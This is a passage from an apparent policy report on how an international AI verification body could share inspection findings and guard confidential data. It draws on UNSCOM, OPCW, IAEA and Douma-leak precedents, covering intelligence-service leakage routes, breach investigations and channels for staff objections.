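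An AI body could send its members the underlying data, a set of findings or only a verdict. For example, suppose inspectors check a site with 100,000 H100 chips for an undeclared training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer's declared work accounts for 95% of the chips' time over a year. The remaining 5% is equivalent to running the whole site for about 18 days. The inspectors assume the chips ran at 40% of top speed in the usual number format. They calculate that the chips could have done about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time and conclude that the developer complied.

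The inspectors may be wrong, because an H100 is about twice as fast in a less precise format. If the developer used that format, the missing time was enough for more than 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the threshold.

If members receive only a verdict of "compliant", nobody outside the body can find this mistake. A suspicious government could base an objection only on its own intelligence, which it may not want to reveal. A verdict exposes very little about the developer, and nobody would gain much by leaking it, but smaller countries without their own intelligence services would have to accept whatever the body told them.

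Findings would include the missing 5%, the assumed speed and the number format. An engineer in any member government could spot the weak assumption from a single page and ask the body to justify it. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement is a useful precedent because it requires inspectors' technical conclusions to include the amount of material they could not account for and the accuracy of that figure.

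With the full data, the engineer could also see when the missing hours occurred. A continuous block of 18 days would look like a hidden training run, while scattered hours would look more like repairs and idle chips. But a competitor or an intelligence service could also learn from the same records how the developer uses its computers.

Member states need enough inspection data to find cases where the body has wrongly cleared another state, because that state will keep quiet and the error will otherwise go uncorrected. They need the data less when the body wrongly accuses a state, since the accused state has its own records and a strong reason to produce them.

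The best default is therefore to send every member the findings, along with the assumptions, margin of error and method of calculation. The body could freely share data that reveal little, such as satellite images of data centres. If a member disputed a step in the findings, a few experts from several governments could repeat the calculation on the developer's premises and report only whether the conclusion still held. Requiring the member to name the disputed step would make it harder to use challenges to obtain secrets. Most members may have to accept conclusions that depend on model weights or dangerous test transcripts without seeing the evidence, and they should know that they are relying on trust in those cases.

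People outside government would have less information. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that developers confidentially file lists of their hardware with a central authority. She also suggests a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. The database would be incomplete, so it could not prove that a developer was complying, but it might contradict an incorrect verdict.

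The body should also publish how many cases its inspectors could not settle. If it can only announce that a state has complied or cheated, its staff will be tempted to report doubtful cases as compliance, because accusing a powerful member on thin evidence is much harder.

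## Keeping inspection data from national intelligence services

Intelligence services often know more than anyone else about a hidden weapons programme, so inspection bodies ask for their help. These services also want to learn about a rival's bases, laboratories and security forces, and inspectors can enter places that spies cannot easily reach. A government may therefore sincerely help an inspection body and also use it to spy.

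### Five routes

A foreign intelligence service interested in the thiodiglycol plant could question one of its country's citizens on the inspection team, hide a transmitter in an instrument that its government donated, or offer a tip about the plant in exchange for a look at the records. It could also wait for whatever the OPCW sends to its country's foreign ministry, or break into the OPCW's network.

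| Route | How the data gets out | Best-documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Lent staff | An expert on loan from a government goes on reporting to it | Iraq in the 1990s, though accounts conflict |
| Supplied equipment | A donated device collects more than the inspection body knows | Iraq from 1996, according to unnamed US officials |
| Intelligence exchange | A service helps to collect or decode evidence and keeps what it wants | Iraq in 1998, which Washington partly confirmed |
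| Lawful receipt | A member state gives its own service a report it was entitled to have | No public case |
| Hacking | A service breaks into the inspection body's network | The OPCW in 2018, an attempt that the Netherlands stopped |

No government is publicly known to have misused inspection data it received lawfully, but that is not very reassuring. Governments may use what the OPCW sends them only for treaty purposes, but these include checking a rival's declaration, and intelligence analysts are often best able to do that. An analyst who has read the declaration will still remember it when she next works on a list of bombing targets.

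### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no satellites or codebreakers, and governments lent it many of its experts. More than 40 countries were assisting it by 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

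Iraq hid documents and materials from the inspectors, and the security units that moved them also guarded Saddam Hussein. Recordings of those units' radio traffic could therefore help a foreign government locate him as well as help inspectors find missile files.

UNSCOM began listening anyway. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a former US marine who led inspections, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. The inspectors had to send the recordings to Israel or Britain for decoding, according to a press report circulated by CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq. They therefore never got the decoded recordings in time to act on them the same day, but the recordings did help them understand how Iraq hid things.

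Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, insisted that UN inspectors controlled this operation. Ritter agreed, and said his team would "dump" anything it learned about Saddam's personal safety. But the team could discard only its own copy, and had no obvious way to check what the services that decoded the recordings had kept. Both men's remarks appear in an article archived by Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN.

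In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the backpack scanners with automated equipment at fixed sites. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to control the results. US officials replied that UNSCOM's leaders had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq discovered the scanners. After the change, the United States collected everything and gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler of Australia, and his American deputy only the parts relevant to disarmament. It kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

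In a separate operation in 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the technicians also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and nobody told UNSCOM about the interception. An American official explained the secrecy to Gellman, the Post's reporter: "We did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might stop operating.

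### Admissions, denials and the end of inspections

The first detailed reports appeared on 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq. Gellman (1999) wrote that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the regime. The reports also suggested that the information had helped Washington choose its targets. Annan's spokesman denied that the Secretary-General had "evidence of any kind". Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone or helped others spy.

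The Clinton administration denied misusing the inspections but confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages. It pointed out that UN resolutions called on governments to help with intelligence, and it blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leaders. The White House and State Department would not discuss the hidden antennas, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they had known nothing about them.

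The eavesdropping that UNSCOM requested is therefore well established. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials, though they were describing their own government's conduct. The evidence about lent staff is weaker still. Vest and Madsen (1999) found that press accounts disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. In one account, a single CIA officer set up a listening device, while in another, several military intelligence officers planted bugs. Vest and Madsen allege that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

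Nobody at the UN was clearly responsible for keeping UNSCOM's inspection data from national intelligence services. A senior UN official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* said that Annan did not directly oversee UNSCOM because it belonged to the Security Council. The Council's members included the governments whose intelligence services were involved.

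The dates suggest that the revelations only made UNSCOM's recovery much harder, although Vest and Madsen concluded that the revelations killed it. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and routine monitoring in October, and the last inspectors left just before the air strikes in December. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, wrote that diplomats thought the reports made the system less likely to survive, and that some feared other UN disarmament work would suffer too. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Butler left at the end of June. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, attributed UNSCOM's apparent demise to Iraq's refusal to disarm and to divisions in the Security Council.

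### How UNMOVIC changed the arrangement

In March 1999 a panel that included many UNSCOM and IAEA staff recommended that future inspections in Iraq be even more intrusive. According to Springer, the panel also wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible and to work only in service of the Security Council's resolutions.

The Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, made its staff international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. It required the chairman to recruit them from as many countries as possible. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. Hans Blix, the Swedish chairman, also decided that governments could tell UNMOVIC where to look but would not get inspection data in return.

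Even under the new rules, Iraq refused to readmit inspectors until September 2002, when it faced the threat of invasion. Inspections resumed that November, and UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 in less than four months before leaving in March 2003 as the war began. No scandal comparable to UNSCOM's followed, which is mildly encouraging, but the inspections were brief and the UNSCOM operations had stayed secret for years.

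One-way intelligence sharing also had a drawback, because a service that receives nothing in return has less reason to share its best information. UNMOVIC could not easily judge what it was given. Blix said afterwards that tips had led to finds at only three sites, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. Most of the tips were probably wrong rather than deliberately poor, since Iraq turned out not to have the weapons. Blix later said he suspected, without proof, that the United States had bugged his home and office, which better staffing rules would not have prevented.

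### The attempt on the OPCW's networks

On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later they parked a rented Citroën beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with the boot facing the building. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the car contained equipment for breaking into wifi networks, identifying their users and intercepting login details, with the antenna under a jacket.

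Dutch military intelligence had been watching the men for two days, with help from a foreign partner. It stopped them at 4.45 that afternoon, while the equipment was running, and escorted them out of the country. The ministry judges that this prevented a hack. Russia dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews.nl (2018). In October a US grand jury indicted seven GRU officers for allegedly carrying out a wider series of hacks.

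The OPCW was then investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the nerve agent poisoning of a former GRU officer in Salisbury, England. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was connected to the Salisbury case, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. One officer's laptop showed searches for a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, and the group had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April. A copy of the indictment held by the National Security Archive identifies Spiez as the laboratory that analysed the Salisbury agent. The searches and tickets therefore make a connection quite likely, though not proven.

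Russia belongs to the OPCW and already receives other members' declarations, so the officers were presumably looking for something that Russia could not obtain lawfully. Stolen login details would have been particularly useful, because the OPCW's logs record who opens each confidential file, and a thief using an employee's password would appear in them under that employee's name. The operation also shows how much an inspection body depends on its host country. The OPCW has no counter-intelligence service, and the Dutch caught the men. This dependence carries a risk, since a host able to detect foreign spies around the building is also able to spy on the organisation inside.

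### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran complains that the IAEA's confidential reports reach the Western press, and also that the agency gives Iranian secrets to Israel. There is good public evidence for the first complaint but weak evidence for the second.

Confidential reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long leaked to the press. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, threatened legal action after Reuters described a report on new centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He said Iran had complained about such leaks for more than two decades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. In November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), published by the Russian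 state outlet Sputnik. But any government that receives these reports could have leaked them, so the leaks do not show that the agency's staff were responsible.

The accusation that Iran's data had gone from the IAEA to Israel took shape in June 2025. On 3 June Iran sent the agency a long formal protest, circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It objected that the IAEA had relied on Israeli intelligence about four old sites, but did not accuse the agency of sharing Iranian data with Israel. Soon afterwards, unnamed Iranian sources said that documents stolen from Israel proved such sharing, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. An Iranian outlet published the first batch on 12 June. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*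 (2025) found no concrete evidence in it. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and not a neutral source, but no independent investigation has publicly confirmed the Iranian claim.

That day the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and on 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament then made the more serious claim that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, an article sympathetic to Iran, acknowledges that Grossi denied the agency had leaked information used to target scientists.

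In September 2025, Iran's intelligence minister alleged that Israel had spied on Grossi and his family, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. This claim also lacks independent confirmation. It does not fit well with the others, because if Israel was spying on Grossi, it could have obtained the agency's secrets without his help. Israel could also have identified Iranian scientists through its own agents.

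The IAEA made its own accusation in a formal report to its members in May 2025. It cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask, says the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that has long been critical of Iran's programme. An inspected state that knows the questions can prepare false answers, so an inspection body has to keep some secrets from the state it is inspecting as well as from that state's rivals. In its June protest, Iran called one paragraph of the IAEA report slander, apparently referring to this finding.

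After the bombing, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until it could be sure that its "nuclear facilities and scientists" were secure, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency's inspectors left in early July. The IAEA (2025) offered to adapt its inspections to Iran's security concerns, as long as they still complied with the existing agreement. By February 2026 inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities at least once, but Iran had told the agency that normal inspections were legally untenable, according to Newsday. In June the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

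After the United States and Iran reached an interim deal that month, Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under it, but an Iranian diplomat insisted that they would have to wait for a final deal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). The war is probably the main reason inspectors lost access. But an unproven accusation can still do harm, because a body that keeps its records confidential cannot easily show that it did not leak them.

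### Safeguards for each route

A secrecy agreement binds the person who signs it, so it can deter an inspector from talking. But the data can also reach intelligence services by other routes, without an inspector disclosing anything.

| Route | Main safeguards | What a secrecy agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lent staff | The body hires and pays everyone itself; states may refuse individual inspectors | Some deterrence, but the inspector's own government may not want to prosecute |
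| Supplied equipment | The body buys its own equipment and lets the inspected state open it | Nothing if the device transmits secretly |
| Intelligence exchange | The body accepts tips, returns nothing and does its own decoding | Little, if a service collects the data first |
| Lawful receipt | Reports contain less detail; members read sensitive files at headquarters | Nothing, since sending the report is authorised |
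| Hacking | The body keeps less data, for less time, on separate networks | Almost nothing against an outsider |

Refusing individual inspectors is a crude safeguard, because nationality is poor evidence of what someone will do. Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors from European countries that had backed a resolution against it, saying that it could not fully trust them. The IAEA complained that this damaged its work. Iran replied that 125 inspectors were still assigned to the country, but that number does not show whether the agency had lost the inspectors who knew the sites best. A right of refusal probably needs a limit, such as a minimum number of experienced inspectors whom the state must accept.

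Dismantling equipment to look for bugs works better if the supplier cannot predict which devices the inspected state will choose. Suppose an inspection body has 20 identical instruments and a government has bugged five of them. If the inspected state dismantles five at random, it has about an 81% chance of picking at least one bugged instrument. If the government bugged only one, the chance falls to 25%. The examiners also have to recognise the bug, which is easier for a hidden antenna than for a few altered lines of software.

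Even when intelligence passes only from a service to the inspection body, the service learns something in return. If inspectors go to a building the day after a tip and later report what they found, the service learns whether its source was reliable. The body can limit what the service learns by mixing suggested sites with others and delaying its reports, but it cannot keep the result from a government entitled to the findings.

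### Who should inspect AI developers

Nearly all intelligence services would be interested in a leading AI model, while few are interested in a chemical plant's yields. Inspectors would be looking for evidence only a few metres from the model, so the developer should plan for attempts to steal it by every route, whoever employs the inspectors.

Past treaties offer some guidance on who should employ inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while wider treaties used an international organisation's inspectors in 47%. These figures show what governments accepted, but they don't show which inspectors leaked least. The article recommends a new international body for AI, modelled partly on the OPCW.

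With bilateral inspectors, leakage to an intelligence service is almost part of the design. Under the US–Soviet missile treaty, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors worked for their own governments, so each host could assume that anything they noticed would reach the other side's intelligence services, and could hide what it had to before they arrived. This arrangement suits chip counts and other checks that reveal little, but not training logs. Countries outside the deal would also have to take the two governments' word for the results.

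Other countries are more likely to believe findings from international civil servants, but such staff may be hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body that cannot match these salaries will be tempted to borrow experts from governments, as UNSCOM did. Paying 30 specialists $1 million each would cost $30 million a year. Figures in Iran's protest put the IAEA's 2024 spending on Iran alone at about €27 million, so governments could afford independent inspectors if they wanted them. An international body would also hold several developers' secrets in one place, making it a better target for hackers than either side of a bilateral deal.

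A mixed team could divide the work between national experts and international staff. Experts from the American and Chinese governments, for example, could examine the inspection equipment and its software beforehand, seal it together, and then leave the building while international staff run the check. Each government could satisfy itself that the check was honest without seeing the other's data. Simply putting an American and a Chinese inspector in the same group would achieve little, because at a Chinese data centre the American would still see Chinese secrets and her Chinese colleague could not prevent it.

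The weakness of this arrangement is that an expert who examines a device also learns how to attack it. She has good reason to report a flaw that both sides could exploit, but equally good reason to keep quiet about one that only her own service knows how to use. Independent engineers should therefore examine the device too, and it should never hold anything as valuable as a model's weights.

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that private and secure methods of inspecting chips could largely address AI companies' fear of spying, and that states accepted having inspectors physically close to nuclear secrets. That precedent is helpful but limited, because a model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto a storage drive.

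The best arrangement probably depends on what the inspectors will see. Bilateral teams are good enough for counting chips and could start quickly. Training records should be inspected by international staff using equipment that both governments have examined. No choice of inspector is safe enough to justify letting a copy of the model weights leave the developer's premises.

An AI body would still need intelligence services to help it find secret data centres. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on their voluntary tips to find undeclared nuclear sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing should trigger some inspections automatically. This would make the body less dependent on tips and give the services less to bargain with. But governments would supply much of that data too, and a government could alter it to get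 inspectors into a rival's data centre.

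## Investigating a breach

Suppose a foreign competitor starts quoting the thiodiglycol plant's exact yield to customers. It may have got the figure from an inspector, an analyst in The Hague, a hacker or one of the company's own engineers. The OPCW has a written procedure for investigating what happened, but the best-known case handled under it, related to a chemical attack in Syria, ended with a tribunal ruling against the OPCW.

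### From allegation to report

The company cannot start an investigation, but its government can. Under the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate any allegation by a member state. Britain should make its complaint in writing and, as far as possible, specify what leaked, when and where, and what damage it expects. The Director-General must also act without a complaint if he has "sufficient indication" that someone has broken a duty to protect confidential information. A sufficient indication is a reasonable belief based on facts he can state.

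A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure, even if it is accidental and harmless. The procedure also covers breaking the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An inspector who left the batch records in a taxi would have violated her obligations even if the driver returned the folder unopened.

The Director-General gives written notice to the states and staff involved, then conducts a preliminary review to see whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to conclude that a violation had occurred. If there is no prima facie case, he can close the investigation and report that result. If there is one and the breach affects a state's interests, he notifies the Executive Council.

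He can then take interim measures. He may remove a suspected employee from certain work, block her access to files, stop her pay or, in a serious case, suspend her. A registered letter must give her the reasons and explain how she can challenge the decision. Against a member state, he can only propose interim action to the Council.

Investigators collect records, interview staff in confidence and consult the states concerned, which may nominate company representatives to take part. Investigators may not coerce anyone, but staff must provide relevant facts. For the thiodiglycol plant, they would probably begin with the OPCW's register of who had opened the file. That register would not show whether the company's own engineer had leaked the figure.

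If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the suspects. If he cannot overcome the delay, he may end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

The final report has two versions. The full version goes to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained. Any member state may request the edited version, which omits confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff. If there was no breach, the report must clear the accused. The report should also propose ways to prevent future breaches.

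### Penalties and immunity

When the Director-General finds a breach, his report must assess its severity using four factors:

- whether it was deliberate, accidental or negligent
- which duties it violated, such as a secrecy agreement or a facility agreement
- the actual or potential damage
- whether anyone gained from it or intended to harm someone else

The Policy does not specify how to weigh the factors. An inspector who sells one unimportant figure has acted worse than a clerk who accidentally e-mails a customer list to a competitor, but the clerk may have caused far more damage.

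Serving staff are subject to the ordinary disciplinary rules and can appeal. The Director-General can censure former staff, bar them from future OPCW jobs or withdraw entitlements without asking for a recommendation from the Joint Disciplinary Committee, an internal advisory body. Former staff may therefore have less protection before a decision than serving staff.

An employee's immunity from prosecution can be waived only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and the Director-General has established who was responsible. The Director-General should also consult governments in confidence about which country could prosecute. The employee can challenge the waiver. If it stands, a member state with jurisdiction is expected under the Policy to start proceedings at the request of the Director-General or an affected state.

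The Director-General considers potential damage when assessing the severity of a breach, but potential damage is not enough to waive an employee's immunity. An employee who copied a Highly Protected file for a foreign intelligence service might therefore keep her immunity if police caught her before she handed it over. An AI body should be able to waive immunity for a serious attempted breach, because it is too late to recover stolen model weights once somebody has used them.

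### The Confidentiality Commission

If Britain is not satisfied with the Director-General's report and further talks fail, it can ask for the Confidentiality Commission to meet. Its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, serve as individuals and take no direction from the Secretariat. They can serve up to three consecutive two-year terms. Their backgrounds may be in law, industry, military security or dispute settlement.

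The Commission handles disputes over breaches. These can be disputes between the OPCW and a member state, disputes between two states that choose to use the Commission, or others that the Conference refers to it. Companies and accused employees cannot bring cases.

Under the OPCW operating procedures, the other side has 30 days to answer a claim, and the chair must offer mediation within 21 days of receiving the answer. If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. If both sides agree, it can instead appoint a five-member conciliation panel, with each side nominating one member. The final report must state whether there was a breach, who was responsible and how much damage it caused, but neither side has to accept the conclusions.

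A decision is binding only if both parties agree to be bound. The Policy provides for such arbitration between two states. The operating procedures also refer to rules for arbitration between international organisations and states, so the OPCW could perhaps agree to be bound in its own disputes with states.

The Commission can also require the Director-General to open an investigation or examine further questions. This is a useful check on a reluctant Director-General, although he would still run the investigation.

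The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission met on 29 October 2025. The Commission meets every year even when it has no case, so it is unclear whether it has ever heard one. The parties have to pay for the proceedings, which gives governments a reason to settle minor complaints privately.

### The Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, on the outskirts of Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no authority to identify the attacker. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). The website strongly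 criticises claims that rebels staged the attack.

In May 2019 a website published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The assessment argued that the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which implied a staged attack. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation into the leak in July.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspector A and Inspector B. They are now publicly known to be Ian Henderson, who wrote the assessment, and Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report. Odette Melono, the Deputy Director-General, led the investigation. She told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020) that two experienced outside investigators had assisted her. They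 interviewed 29 current staff, former staff and outsiders, and examined e-mails and other electronic evidence. The investigation ended in February 2020, after lasting well beyond the three months after which a progress report should follow.

According to the OPCW, Henderson had a minor supporting role and was not a member of the fact-finding mission. Its team leader told him in July 2018 to stop contacting outsiders about the cylinders, but he engaged university professors the next month. He misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially hired them, then misled a senior official to get written permission for the work. Henderson said the USB drive he gave the professors contained only public material, but the investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also sent drafts through his personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had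 no need to know its contents.

Whelan left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. The investigators found that he continued to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. They also reported that he had agreed in writing to the published interim report.

The report calls these breaches serious, deliberate and premeditated, but the investigators lacked the evidence to establish that either man had given the assessment to the website. The evidence is strongest against Henderson, because the investigators could examine the USB drive and question the professors about it. The report's explanation of the breaches' severity is less satisfactory, because it relies on people having used the assessment to attack the OPCW's credibility. Much of that damage followed from the assessment's publication, and the investigators could not establish who was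 responsible for publishing it.

The OPCW responded by making confidentiality training compulsory and requiring staff to confirm in writing each year that they understood their duties. It also reviewed its rules, partly by comparing them with those of six other organisations. These measures might prevent another employee from using Gmail for secret files, but they would do little to stop one who used it because he thought his superiors were ignoring evidence.

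### What the inspectors said in their defence

Both men refused to give evidence to the investigators, according to the OPCW. Al-Bab reports that Whelan replied to an interview request with questions and demands about the investigation's procedure and scope.

Whelan (2026) gives his own account. He claims that the final Douma report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also omitted that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site were no higher than in the natural environment. He wrote to Arias in March 2019 and later asked for a meeting, before the engineering assessment appeared online. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. Whelan says he then e-mailed two former colleagues asking for help reaching Arias, but the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions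 were "to not engage with this person".

Whelan says the OPCW itself submitted that message to the tribunal that later heard his case. If he has quoted it accurately, it is evidence that Arias refused to discuss his concerns, but it does not show that the Douma findings were false. The instruction could also have had an ordinary purpose, since the OPCW was investigating a leak and had reason to limit contact between staff and a possible suspect. Whelan says the OPCW told him on the same day that he was one.

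Henderson's position was narrower. A United Nations (2020) record quotes a speaker, evidently Henderson, who held the OPCW in high regard, wanted science and engineering to settle the disagreement, and stressed that he was not a whistleblower. Arias agreed that neither man was a whistleblower, but for a different reason. He told member states that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

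There are good reasons to doubt some of the inspectors' criticisms. Henderson lacked access to witness interviews, laboratory results and independent assessments of the cylinders. Whelan left before the mission did most of its analysis. Al-Bab reports that Whelan's original draft considered non-chemical causes but did not rule out a chemical attack, and that the final report addressed most of the evidence that his supporters said the OPCW had suppressed.

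Syria, which many governments blamed for the attack, asked the OPCW why it had not examined the substance of the leaked documents. *Note Verbal* (2020), from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, includes the OPCW's reply that the investigation concerned only whether staff had violated their duty of confidentiality. This is a reasonable limit on a leak inquiry, since a true document can still be secret. But Arias also used his briefing on the inquiry to call the inspectors' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", although the inquiry had not set out to test them.

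Syria also asked why Henderson's use of outside professors was a breach when the mission itself had consulted three outside experts. The OPCW answered that its Secretariat had authorised the mission's exchanges and put safeguards in place, while Henderson had shared confidential information without permission or protection. It had also made its outside investigators sign secrecy agreements, given them laptops with encrypted disks and kept all the evidence itself. This is a fairly good answer to the confidentiality complaint, but comparing the experts' reports with Henderson's assessment, as Syria wanted, would have required a separate scientific review.

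### The Tribunal's ruling

Arias censured Whelan in 2020 and, according to Whelan, barred him for life from working at the OPCW. Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The Tribunal hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff.

The Tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025. Al-Bab and Whelan disagree about Douma, but both say he won damages over the way the OPCW had penalised him. Al-Bab reports that the judges upheld his due process complaint and awarded him €20,000; he had originally sought €350,000. Whelan says the Tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. Al-Bab adds that the Tribunal apparently called for the OPCW to withdraw the investigation report because of flaws in the disciplinary procedure, although the report was still online in May 2026.

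Whelan presents the ruling as vindication, and it does support his complaint about how the OPCW treated him. But Al-Bab is right that the Tribunal was not deciding what happened in Douma. An unfair procedure also doesn't prove that he never disclosed confidential information. The ruling came more than five years after the penalty, which is too late for someone whose career depends on clearing their name quickly.

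Employment tribunals may also give little protection to staff who challenge a report. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* criticises the same Tribunal's decision in a case against the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had withdrawn a report less than 24 hours after publishing it, and Zambon said he was later demoted and isolated. The network objects that the Tribunal did not recognise him as a whistleblower, although the WHO's own appeals board had thought he was most likely entitled to protection. The network campaigns for whistleblowers and is not neutral, but the case suggests that a right of appeal may not be enough to make staff feel safe.

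### How to report a suspected false finding

An OPCW inspector can discuss her doubts with colleagues who need to know about the case and can write to the Director-General. Arias has said that the OPCW encourages "serious and professional" internal debate, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*. If the Director-General rejects her concerns, she cannot take confidential evidence to an outside expert or a friendly government without his express authorisation. The definition of a breach has no exception for good intentions, though they might make the breach less severe.

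A former employee is in a harder position because she no longer has a work-related need to know. The OPCW's investigators cited Whelan's letter to Arias as evidence that he wanted continued influence over the Douma investigation. They did not clearly treat the letter as a breach, but citing it could discourage others from raising concerns this way, which should be the safest.

Letting staff publish secrets whenever they sincerely believe a finding is wrong carries serious risks. They could expose witnesses like those the Douma mission kept anonymous for their protection, and an inspector may not know what else her colleagues have found. A government could also pressure one of its citizens on the staff to invent a scientific dispute. But if staff are authorised to raise objections only with the person defending the finding, a correct objection may be dismissed, and an employee who feels ignored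 is more likely to leak.

An AI body should therefore give staff a protected way to challenge a finding. Suppose an analyst thinks the finding on the data centre described earlier is wrong because the inspectors assumed the chips used a slower number format. She would file her objection on the body's secure network with a reviewer who does not report to the body's head. The rules would authorise this disclosure in advance, so it could not be a breach. The reviewer and two specialists would read all the relevant evidence, including records she had never seen, and reply within 60 days.

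Member states would receive a short notice of the objection, stating whether the finding still stood and, if possible, why. The original finding would remain in force during the review, so that nobody could object simply to delay it. Former staff should keep the right to submit objections about their own work, but should not automatically regain access to the files.

If the reviewer missed the deadline, the analyst could take her objection to a closed session of the governing council. A court or disciplinary panel should consider whether she had tried these routes before speaking publicly. Even if she had, the treaty should never excuse publishing model weights or usable weapons instructions, because she can tell the public that the body ignored her objection without releasing either.

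### Separating the roles in an AI body

The OPCW's Director-General opens the investigation, oversees it, decides the outcome and chooses the penalties. He also manages the organisation whose mistakes may have caused the breach. If staff leaked information to challenge one of the organisation's findings, he has a strong interest in defending that finding. As Director-General, Arias gave the investigation to his deputy and brought in outsiders, which helped, but they reported to him and he decided the penalties.

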